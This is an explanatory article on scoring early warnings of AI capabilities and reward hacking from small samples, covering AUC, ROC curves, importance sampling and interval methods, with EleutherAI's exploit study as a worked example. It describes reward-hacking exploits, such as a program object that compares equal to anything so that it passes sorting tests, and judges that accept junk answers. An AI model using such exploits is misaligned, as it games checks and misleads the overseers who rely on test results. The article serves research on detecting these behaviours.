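# Scoring early-warning predictions of AI capabilities and exploits when only a few test runs exist

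## What is an early-warning prediction, and why are there so few runs to test it on?

An early-warning prediction is a forecast that an AI model will acquire some ability or bad habit during training, made before that behaviour is common enough to see. Researchers base these forecasts on measurements taken early in training or before it begins. The ability might be completing a repeated sequence or answering exam questions. The bad habit is usually a way of scoring well on a task without doing it. A developer with a reliable forecast could inspect the training, change it or stop it. Reliability is hard to establish statistically because researchers often have only a dozen or two examples to check a forecast against.

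### What emerges, and when it counts

A run is one training of one model from start to finish. The developer chooses the settings (the model's size, the data, the size of each update), which together are called the recipe. The developer also adds a random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can test the model as it was at that moment.

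Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. A capability is the ability to do a task, and a model can gain one from either kind of training. An exploit is a specific way to get a high score by taking advantage of a flaw in the scoring procedure, and reward hacking is the use of exploits.

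In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) define a hack as an answer with a high proxy reward, the imperfect score used in training, and a low gold reward, which measures the intended task. They trained models to write programs against an incomplete set of tests. At one checkpoint, the model answered a sorting problem with an object that compares as equal to anything, so it passed every comparison with the right answer without sorting anything. Over the run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats this behavior as closely related to specification gaming, the broader practice of meeting an objective as written but not as intended.

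A capability or exploit emerges when it passes a stated threshold of frequency or success, but researchers set that threshold quite differently. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, put the onset of reward hacking at the first training step where at least half of the model's sampled attempts are hacks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, require only a rise of five percentage points above the starting level, at two tests in a row. An exploit that starts near zero and levels off at 20% of answers has therefore emerged under the second rule but not the first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first used a relative threshold, half of each run's own maximum, but switched to absolute thresholds after one odd late measurement in one model made that definition fail.

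A case is the unit that a researcher predicts and scores, such as a run, a checkpoint, or one exploit type in one model. A case is positive if emergence occurred during the observed period and negative otherwise.

### How researchers make the predictions

One of the earlier attempts used the loss curve, the record of a model's error during training. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders. Such networks sometimes memorise their training examples quickly but begin to solve new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. In one run, the network had nearly memorised its examples within 300 steps but needed about 7,000 to generalise. The researchers varied two training settings over a grid and compared how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps with accuracy on new examples at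 step 10,000. The two measures showed similar patterns across the grid, so early oscillation could give a hint of later generalisation with little compute.

They also could not confirm that a network would never generalise, since nobody can train one forever. They therefore fitted a curve that uses the share of the data a network trains on to predict the step at which it generalises, and gave up on any run that had not generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted step. A run is censored if it ends before emergence but emergence might have occurred later. If a censored run is scored as an ordinary negative, a correct prediction may be marked as wrong.

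Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked about the next model instead of the rest of a run: if today's models do no better than chance on a task, will a stronger one? They had several users in mind, among them developers choosing training data and policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Their method relies on fine-tuning, a short extra training on examples of the task, which makes the capability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples, the weaker the model that suffices. They described performance as flat and then rising,

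performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B the floor, A the slope of the rise, and E the loss below which performance leaves the floor. They then fitted the way E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D, as E = k × (log D)^α + C, and extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The predicted E fell within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks, and in some cases the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the computation. Four benchmarks are also only four cases.

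More recent predictors take several approaches. Some follow a trend across checkpoints, as the research group EleutherAI did with estimated exploit rates on six positives and ten negatives. Others, including those of Howe and Beigi and colleagues, look for a precursor, a component or skill that forms inside the model before the visible behaviour. A third approach is to audit before training. Lyu and colleagues trained a model against a judge, a second language model that marks answers right or wrong and sometimes accepts junk such as a lone opening bracket. For each kind of junk, they multiplied the rate at which the model produces it before reward training by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a string that makes up 2% of answers and passes half the time would produce 256 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 2.6, undeserved rewards per step. They call this figure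 the string's exposure and expect the string with the highest exposure to be the first to dominate the model's answers. Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to a few runs that need little compute, then use it to simulate a new training recipe before anyone trains with it.

### Scores, probabilities and alarms

These methods do not all produce the same kind of output, and the kind of output affects how to grade them. Exposure is a predictor score, a number that is higher when emergence is thought more likely. It need not be a probability, and 2.6 is not one. A score is enough for ranking risks, for example to decide which of fourteen loopholes to patch first. Deng and colleagues similarly used their simulator to compare orderings of the same training problems, and found orderings under which training ran 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant.

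A probability forecast states the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. A developer needs one when both acting and not acting could cost money. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and would reliably catch an exploit that otherwise spoils $200,000 worth of training. The inspection pays for itself when the chance of the exploit exceeds 10,000/200,000, or 5%. The developer can't decide whether to inspect a run just by knowing that it has the highest score of the month, because all of the month's runs may be safe.

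An alarm is a yes-or-no warning raised at a specific time, usually when a score crosses a threshold. It is used to stop a run or have someone look at it. Under Howe's rules, a predictor may raise one alarm per run. The lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to emergence, and an alarm after emergence earns no credit.

A score can serve as an alarm once we set a threshold, but to convert it into a believable probability we need a record of how often emergence followed scores of that size. A field with few runs lacks that record.

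For alarms, the basic bookkeeping is a table with two rows and two columns. Take an invented example of sixteen runs, six positive and ten negative, with alarms in seven of them:

| | Emergence occurred | No emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5 hits | 2 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 8 correct silences |

The hit rate is 5/6, or 83%. The false-alarm rate, the share of negatives on which an alarm is raised, is 2/10, or 20%. The alarm was right about 13 of the 16 runs, or 81%, but an alarm that never went off would have been right about 10 of them, or 63%, so it helps to score the positives and negatives separately.

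The numbers are also coarse. If one more of the six positive runs had produced no warning, the hit rate would have dropped from 83% to 67%, with no possible value in between.

### Why the cases are few

The most obvious reason for the shortage is that each new independent case generally requires a new training run. Deng and colleagues assembled an unusually large collection of 325 runs, using models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The runs took about 9,000 hours of processor time, or about 28 hours each. Even so, they cover only 33 recipes, with about ten runs per recipe.

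Nobody repeats frontier training runs in this way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Repeating each of those runs nine more times with new seeds would have cost another $4.5 billion, nearly as much as the whole R&D compute budget. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Developers run many smaller experiments that predictors can learn from, but they train the model they most want a warning about only once.

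Published models are of limited help because their makers typically release one run per configuration, so an outsider cannot see how a second run would have differed. Howe examined five sets of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of small open language models, and found that all five learned the same copying skill at about 2.1 billion tokens of training, which left no difference between runs to predict. *PolyPythias* (2025), a rare exception, added 45 pretraining runs to the family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five small sizes.

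The other shortage is of one kind of outcome, and money does not fix it because a behaviour may not appear. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning runs that did not produce high rates of hacking at any scale the team could afford. The team then turned to fine-tuning models on exploits directly. In Lyu and colleagues' work, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting model were junk of the relevant kinds, and the runs that began without planted junk showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To get any runs with exploitation, they planted the patterns through fine-tuning, and exploitation still occurred in only 12 of their 36 main runs. Planting is a reasonable remedy, but it leaves open how well the same predictor would do on exploits that a model finds by itself.

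Conversely, every run may acquire the behaviour. The right-hand column of the table is then empty, and an alarm that always goes off looks perfect.

### The same recipe with different outcomes

Evidence from small models suggests that the same training recipe can produce a capability in some runs and not in others, so repeated runs are needed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to complete a repeated sequence, such as supplying the 9 when a string of digits ending in 9 is repeated without its last digit. They said the capability had emerged if the correct token was the model's most likely output at the final checkpoint. For the runs that passed, they looked through the 154 checkpoints for the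 first at which this was true.

At the smaller sizes, some seeds had not learned the task by the end of training. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, though at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The tasks were elementary, the main analysis used a single prompt for each, and no model reached a billion parameters, so we can't infer from these results how much luck affects what a frontier model learns.

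Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same kind of split with far more repetitions. Because training large models from scratch many times was too expensive, they took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further, 80 times for each mixture of data. The mixtures combined news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 5% of the data was exam questions, most of the 80 copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies fell into two groups, one still near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around the guessing level or better. The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues measured the model's error on a continuous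 scale, so all-or-nothing grading, which some researchers say creates the illusion of sudden emergence, cannot be the whole explanation. On their account, the chance that a run succeeds changes gradually with scale or data.

If that is right, whether a capability will emerge has to be predicted separately for each run. Suppose ten training runs use the same recipe but different random seeds, and seven acquire a capability. A forecaster who knows only the recipe can do no better than give each run a 70% chance. That forecast is calibrated, but it can't identify the three runs that will fail. To identify them, the forecaster needs a measurement that differs between runs, such as an early loss curve or a test of an early checkpoint.

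A single run is also weak evidence of how often its recipe succeeds, and even ten runs leave some uncertainty. If the true chance of success at some size were 75%, ten seeds would all succeed with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. The ten successes out of ten at 160 million parameters make a much lower chance implausible, but they do not show that an eleventh seed would have learned the task.

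## How does the area under the ROC curve score a predictor?

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a predictor's scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half. Scores unrelated to the outcome give an AUC of about 0.5, and scores that place every positive above every negative give 1. An AUC below 0.5 means that positives tend to score lower than negatives.

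### From thresholds to a curve

Each alarm threshold has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. In the invented sixteen-run example, the threshold gave a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A lower threshold might catch the positive that this one missed, but it would probably also raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold.

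Here is an invented example with seven runs, small enough to work by hand:

| Run | Score | Did the exploit emerge? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Yes |
| B | 7 | No |
| C | 6 | Yes |
| D | 4 | Yes |
| E | 4 | No |
| F | 2 | No |
| G | 1 | No |

To draw the curve, start with a threshold so high that no run triggers an alarm, then lower it past one score at a time:

| Alarm if the score is at least | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
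|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 0/4 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| 2 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/3 | 4/4 |

The curve moves up by a third whenever the threshold passes a positive, and right by a quarter whenever it passes a negative. Runs D and E have the same score, so the threshold passes them together and the curve moves diagonally up and to the right.

To find the area, we cut it into four vertical strips, each a quarter wide. The first strip has a height of 1/3 and an area of 1/12. The top of the second slopes from 2/3 to 1, so its average height is 5/6 and its area is 5/24. The last two have a height of 1 and an area of 1/4 each. The total is 2/24 + 5/24 + 12/24 = 19/24, or about 0.79.

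### The area as a count of pairs

Comparing each positive run with each negative run gives the same number. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs. Run A scores higher than all four negatives, which gives 4 points. Run C scores higher than three of them, which gives 3. Run D scores higher than F and G and ties with E, which gives 2.5. The total is 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79.

The calculations agree because each strip under the curve belongs to one negative, and the height of the strip is the share of positives that score above that negative. The strip for run B is 1/3 high because only one of the three positives, run A, has a higher score than B. Averaging the heights over all the negatives gives the share of all pairs in the right order. A tie produces a sloping top, whose average height includes half of the tied positive. With m positives scoring x₁ to xₘ and n negatives scoring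 y₁ to yₙ, the formula is

AUC = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where S is 1 if xᵢ is larger than yⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if xᵢ is smaller.

Statisticians already used this pair count, called the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, proved that it equals the area under the ROC curve. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 5 Empirical AUC* goes through the proof and checks the result on 110 medical cases, where both methods give 0.8607.

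Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the result to radiologists using one reader's ratings of 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs, and the reader scored 2,642 points on them, for an AUC of 0.893. We can therefore think of the AUC as the chance that the reader, shown one random scan of each kind, would pick out the abnormal one. This interpretation holds whatever distribution the scores follow. Hanley and McNeil also warned that the pairs are not independent, because each scan appears in many of them, and a standard error has to allow for that.

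### EleutherAI's sixteen cases

In 2026 EleutherAI used the AUC to test whether measurements from the first few checkpoints could predict which exploits a model would later learn. The team had about 1,200 programming problems, each with a known flaw in its automatic checker. An answer counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker but failed a sound one.

The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, a language model with 20 billion parameters, on examples of some types of exploit, then measured how often it used other types. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, GPT-OSS-20b used unfamiliar exploits in about 25% of its answers after similar fine-tuning, even when nobody asked it to look for them. Qwen 3 32B, a larger model from another family, did so in fewer than 5%.

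Each case was one exploit type in one model. The main analysis covered eight types and left out two that a model can commit by accident when it writes poor code. A case was positive if the exploit rate passed 10% at any time before the end of training, a threshold the team chose arbitrarily and did not vary. In the exploit-trained model, six types passed the threshold and two did not. The other eight negatives were the same eight types in a control model, which the team had fine-tuned on material without exploits and which never learned to use them. EleutherAI describes two control models, one trained on ordinary benchmark data and one on "misaligned" data, but a total of sixteen cases means the analysis can have included only one of them.

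### Estimating a rate too low to observe

To score these cases, the team needed to estimate each exploit's rate while it was still very low. Ordinary sampling is inefficient at that stage. The team saw two exploits in about 10,000 answers from the first checkpoint. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that n ordinary samples will almost always contain no examples of an event whose probability is well below 1/n. The estimate is then zero whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller.

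Importance sampling avoids this by drawing samples from a different source, where the event is common, and correcting for the change. Instead of counting as 1, each success counts as the probability of the sampled text under the original model divided by its probability under the source. If the source produces a text a thousand times as often as the model does, an exploit that follows from it counts as a thousandth. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples, including those without an exploit. EleutherAI took the openings of answers from such a source and had the model under study complete them.

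This estimate is correct on average, but an individual estimate can still be far too low. Suppose a model reaches an exploit by a common route once in 1,000 answers and by a rare route once in a million, while the source takes the rare route half the time and the common route once in 100,000. In 1,000 samples from the source, we would expect about 500 exploits by the rare route. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, so together they give an estimate of about one in a million. The common route has a 99% chance of never appearing, and the estimate is then a thousand times too low. In the other 1% of cases, the common route appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is a hundred times too high. Averaged over many attempts, these estimates equal the true rate.

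Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is, in many settings, roughly exp(D). Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For a rare event, the two distributions are the source and the original distribution restricted to occasions when the event happens. In the example above, exp(D) is about 98,000, close to the number of samples we would need to see the common route once.

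Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. It depends on the weight of an occurrence of the event that the original model would typically produce, divided by the event's true probability. The relative error disappears if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. In the example, the ratio is about 100,000, so 1,000 samples are far too few and even 100,000 would be unreliable.

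EleutherAI had a similar problem. To save computation, the team generated only one to three answers for each combination of problem, checkpoint and length of opening. The source also favoured answers that set out to exploit the checker, while most early exploits looked accidental. Of the 56 exploits that ordinary sampling found at checkpoint 15, 62.5% had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the model's reasoning. The estimates for all exploit types together compare with the observed rates as follows:

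| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Observed rate | Estimated ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 0.017 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |

The last column is recalculated from the other two, because EleutherAI's published ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are a tenth of what its own figures give. Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000. Some later estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a rate.

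### The results, in pairs

For each case, the team fitted a straight line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number, using only checkpoints up to a cutoff. They used the slope, rather than the estimate itself, as the predictor score, and took a steeper rise to mean that emergence was more likely. Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate does not necessarily lead to an earlier onset, which is some reason to prefer a trend to a starting level. However, each line used only two or three checkpoints, and with two, the slope depends only on the difference between two noisy estimates. EleutherAI also tried more elaborate statistical models, but these did not predict any better.

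The team compared three sources for importance sampling: a model related to the model under study, an unrelated model, and a language model prompted to write suitable text. They also tested a fourth method without importance sampling, in which they tracked the probability that the model under study assigned to ready-made examples of exploits.

| Method | AUC at checkpoint 5 or 6 | AUC at checkpoint 12 or 14 |
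|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, related model | 0.90 (54 of 60 pairs) | 1.00 (60 of 60) |
| Importance sampling, unrelated model | 0.63 (38 of 60) | 0.82 (49 of 60) |
| Importance sampling, prompted model | 0.27 (16 of 60) | 0.52 (31 of 60) |
| Probability of example exploits | 0.50 (30 of 60) | 0.45 (27 of 60) |

EleutherAI published only the AUCs, but the pair counts follow from them. Six positives and ten negatives form 60 pairs, so without ties the AUC is always a multiple of 1/60. An AUC of 0.82, for instance, means that 49 pairs were ranked correctly, since 49/60 is 0.8167. Each pair changes the AUC by about 0.017, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.45 in the last row is only three pairs.

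A single case can change the AUC much more than a single pair can, because each positive appears in ten pairs and each negative in six. Moving one negative from the top of the ranking to the bottom would raise the AUC by 6/60, or 0.10, enough to account for the whole improvement from 0.90 to 1.00.

The prompted model's score of 0.27 is worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.73, but a forecaster would have to know in advance to do that. At the later cutoff the same method scored 0.52, so reversing the ranking there would not have helped.

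EleutherAI calls the results promising but inconclusive. Its main concern is that the task was too easy, because it mostly involved telling a model trained on exploits from one trained on something else. Of the 60 pairs, 48 compared the two models. The control data also differed from the exploit data in style, format and content, while the training and test exploits were all similar programming problems. The best method ranked the exploit-trained model's two negatives below all six positives, which EleutherAI found encouraging, but it would not draw a firm conclusion from two cases. It also notes that a model in real training could find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

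The published comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the trend in exploits found by ordinary sampling. At checkpoint 15, when the overall rate was still below half a percent, ordinary sampling had already found 56 exploits. This baseline probably would not have been enough for every case, though. Ordinary sampling found nothing for four of the eight types before checkpoint 25, so a simple count would have tied them with any control case that also had none. Importance sampling produced non-zero estimates for those four types from the first checkpoint, so it could at least rank them.

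### Why a ranking suited these estimates

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every slope in EleutherAI's study by a million, or replacing the slopes with the ranks 1 to 16, would not change it. An estimate that is too low by a factor of 100,000 does not lower the AUC if the positives still have steeper slopes than the negatives. The errors can also vary. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the overall estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the observed rate rose, yet the slopes at the later cutoff still put all 60 pairs in the right order.

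A score that depends on the size of the estimates would have given a very different verdict. Wu and Hilton, who wanted accurate probabilities, graded each estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when q equals p. An estimate 10% too low has a loss of less than 0.01. EleutherAI's estimate for the first checkpoint would have a loss of about 97,000. Both gradings are reasonable, but they answer different questions. EleutherAI concludes that its estimates cannot certify that a training run is unlikely to produce reward hacking, and a perfect AUC does not alter that.

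The AUC also does not require choosing a threshold. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) observe that people often have to evaluate a classifier before its threshold is known, for example because clinics with different patients will need different ones. Similarly, a developer who can inspect a run without stopping training would choose a lower threshold than one who has to stop. EleutherAI did not need a threshold because it was comparing methods rather than setting an alarm.

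### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it cannot be used to check whether they are accurate as probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives every positive a 2% chance of emergence and every negative a 1% chance. Its AUC is 1, the same as that of a predictor that gives every positive 99% and every negative 1%. A developer who inspects any run with a chance above 5% would inspect none of the positives using the first predictor and all of them using the second.

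The base rate does not affect the AUC either. If EleutherAI's study had included 1,000 negatives instead of ten, with scores spread in the same way, the AUC would have been the same, but an alarm could have been much less useful. With a hit rate of 5/6 and a false-alarm rate of 20%, ten negatives produce two false alarms, so five of seven alarms are correct. With 1,000 negatives, the same rates produce 200 false alarms, so only five of 205 alarms are correct.

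The AUC also treats all misordered pairs alike, although some matter more than others. An AUC of 0.90 on these cases means six misordered pairs. For example, one negative might score above all six positives, so an alarm that catches every positive would raise one false alarm. Or one positive might score below six of the negatives, so a developer could catch five positives with no false alarms, but catching the sixth would mean accepting six. The AUC is the same for both predictors, but which is better depends on how bad a missed exploit is compared with a needless inspection. The curve would show the difference. *Chapter 5 Empirical AUC* recommends plotting it for another reason. If all the measured points lie at low false-alarm rates, much of the area may be under a long straight line with no data in between.

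Finally, the AUC does not measure how early a warning comes. EleutherAI counted a case as positive if its exploit rate passed 10% at any point in training. For all types together, the observed rate passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, well after the later cutoff. If every positive had emerged at checkpoint 16, just after that cutoff, the same scores would still have had an AUC of 1.00, but a developer would have had almost no time to act on them.

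## How uncertain is an AUC computed from a dozen cases?

An AUC measured on a dozen cases is a rough estimate of the true AUC, which is the value we would get from an unlimited supply of similar cases. If a predictor scores 0.90 on six positives and ten negatives, its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true AUC) is about 0.09, and its true AUC could plausibly be as low as 0.6. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that should produce ranges containing the true AUC in 95% of repeated studies. The calculations below treat all cases as independent, although cases from the same model often are not.

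### Why sixty pairs are worth about ten

If the 60 pairs from six positives and ten negatives were independent trials, each with a 90% chance of success, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/60), or 0.039. The real uncertainty is larger because the errors are not independent. A positive with an unusually low score falls below several negatives at once.

To find out how much larger, we need the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The variance of an average depends on how each pair varies together with every other pair and with itself. Sixty pairs give 60 × 60, or 3,600, combinations:

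| Combination | Number | Covariance | Value if A = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair with itself | 60 | A(1 − A) | 0.0900 |
| Same negative, different positives | 60 × 5 = 300 | Q₁ − A² | 0.0082 |
| Same positive, different negatives | 60 × 9 = 540 | Q₂ − A² | 0.0426 |
| No case in common | 60 × 45 = 2,700 | 0 | 0 |

Here A is the true AUC. Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If the two comparisons were unrelated, each of these chances would be A², so the excess over A² measures how far they succeed or fail together. Multiplying each covariance by its number of combinations, adding up and dividing by 3,600 gives the variance. For m positives and n negatives, this simplifies to the formula that Hanley and McNeil published:

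variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

We can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting in the data, but Hanley and McNeil also offered a shortcut. If the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, then

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The formula becomes

(0.090 + 5 × 0.0082 + 9 × 0.0426)/60 = 0.0086,

and the square root is 0.093. That is more than twice the standard error for 60 separate trials. To reach 0.093 with separate pairs, we would need only 10 or 11 of them. Three quarters of the variance comes from pairs that share a positive, because there are so few positives.

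The shortcut does not depend heavily on the exponential assumption. Hanley and McNeil compared it with several other distributions and found similar standard errors, with the exponential version giving slightly larger ones for AUCs of 0.8 or more. For our sixteen cases, assuming two bell curves of equal width would give a standard error of 0.082 instead of 0.093. A larger problem is that we have to use the estimate, 0.90, in place of the unknown true AUC. If the true AUC were 0.80, the standard error would be 0.125.

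The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Here it runs from 0.72 to 1.08, although no AUC can be above 1. Hanley and McNeil warned that estimates near 1 spread further downwards than upwards, and they advised against a symmetric interval when the expected number of misordered pairs is below about five. They based this count on the equivalent number of independent pairs. Our pairs are equivalent to about ten independent ones, of which we would expect one to be misordered.

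### Intervals that allow for the ceiling

A method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 avoids assumptions about the distribution of scores. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, give its formula alongside several others. For each positive, we calculate the share of negatives that score below it. For each negative, we calculate the share of positives that score above it. If s₁² is the variance of the positives' shares and s₀² that of the negatives' shares, the variance of the AUC is

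s₁²/m + s₀²/n.

The standard error depends on which pairs are misordered. Suppose one negative scores above all six positives and all other pairs are in order. Each positive then scores above nine of the ten negatives, so the positives' shares are all 0.9 and s₁² is zero. The negatives' shares are nine 1s and one 0, with a variance of 0.1, and the standard error is √(0.1/10), or 0.10. If the six misordered pairs instead involve three positives and three negatives (the lowest positive falls below three negatives, the next below two and the next below one), the standard error is 0.077. DeLong's method takes account of the ranking, but it estimates the variance for one class from only six numbers and for the other from only ten.

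An interval of 1.96 DeLong standard errors on each side of the AUC can still go past 1. The logit interval stays below 1 because it is computed in log odds, ln(A/(1 − A)), which have no upper limit, and then converted back to an AUC. For an AUC of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.093, the log odds are 2.20 and their standard error is 0.093/(0.9 × 0.1), or 1.03. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.18 to 4.21 in log odds, or from 0.54 to 0.99 as an AUC.

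Robert Newcombe's 2006 method calculates a separate standard error for each candidate value of the true AUC. The interval includes every candidate whose distance from the estimate is at most 1.96 times that candidate's standard error. For a true AUC of 0.65, the standard error would be 0.145, so an estimate of 0.90 is 1.7 standard errors away and 0.65 stays in the interval. For 0.60, the standard error would be 0.150, so the estimate is 2.0 standard errors away and 0.60 is excluded. Newcombe also replaced m and n in the numerator of the variance formula with their average, so that the formula treats the two classes alike. On our example, his interval runs from 0.61 to 0.98.

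The bootstrap simulates repeated studies by resampling the data. We draw six positives at random from the six we have, putting each back after drawing it, and do the same with the ten negatives. We then recalculate the AUC and repeat the process thousands of times. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) recommends drawing from each class separately when the study design fixes the class sizes. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The basic version flips that range around the original estimate, so a long tail below the estimate becomes a long tail above it.

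The ranking with one negative above all six positives is simple enough to work out by hand. Each copy of that negative lowers a resample's AUC by 0.1. About 35% of resamples contain no copy and have an AUC of 1, and fewer than 2% contain more than three. The percentile interval therefore runs from 0.7 to 1.0, and the basic interval from 0.8 to 1.1.

| Method | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|
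| Symmetric | 0.72 to 1.08 |
| Logit | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| Newcombe | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Percentile bootstrap, one misplaced negative | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Basic bootstrap, one misplaced negative | 0.80 to 1.10 |

All five use the same number of cases and the same AUC, so a reader needs to know which method produced a published interval. When a paper gives only an AUC and a number of cases, a reader can calculate a standard error with the formula from Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, which is √(A(1 − A)/(0.75N − 1)), where A is the AUC and N is the total number of cases. For sixteen cases and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is 0.090. They designed the formula for classes of similar size, and it did badly in their simulations when one class was nine times as large as the other.

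### How often the intervals contain the true AUC

Simulations can check these methods because the researcher sets the true AUC. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) uses this approach for banks, which also have few positives because a portfolio may contain hundreds of borrowers but only a handful who default in a given year. Tasche simulated credit scores with a true AUC of 0.716 for 250 borrowers who repaid and between 5 and 50 who defaulted, 100 times for each number of defaults. He also ran the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the scores separate the classes at all.

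| Defaults | Basic bootstrap contained the true AUC | Symmetric interval contained it | Mann-Whitney test failed to detect a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 29 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 13 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| 25 | 93 | 93 | 0 |

With five defaults, both intervals were too narrow and the test missed a real effect more often than it found one, even with 250 repaying borrowers in the sample. With only 100 repetitions, each coverage figure could easily be off by two to four points, so the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

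Tasche also simulated a rating system with 17 grades, where ties are common. In one sample, all five defaulters happened to fall close together near the bad end of the scale, which produced both a high AUC and a small standard error. The estimated AUC was 0.952 and the symmetric interval ran from 0.90 to 1.00, although the true AUC was 0.714.

The bootstrap struggles partly because a small class has few distinct resamples. Six positives can produce only 462, and 1,000 draws in Tasche's experiment produced about 323 of them. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) later compared bootstrap versions using realistic score distributions built from 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. It drew thousands of samples from each distribution, with as few as ten cases per sample. The basic bootstrap, which Tasche had used, was nearly always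 the least reliable. The percentile bootstrap was reliable in the widest range of settings, but for AUCs in small samples, BCa intervals, which correct for bias and skew, contained the true value more often. In a typical setting, the percentile interval needed about 25 cases to contain the true AUC 92.5% of the time. Intervals contained the true value less often when the classes were very unequal in size.

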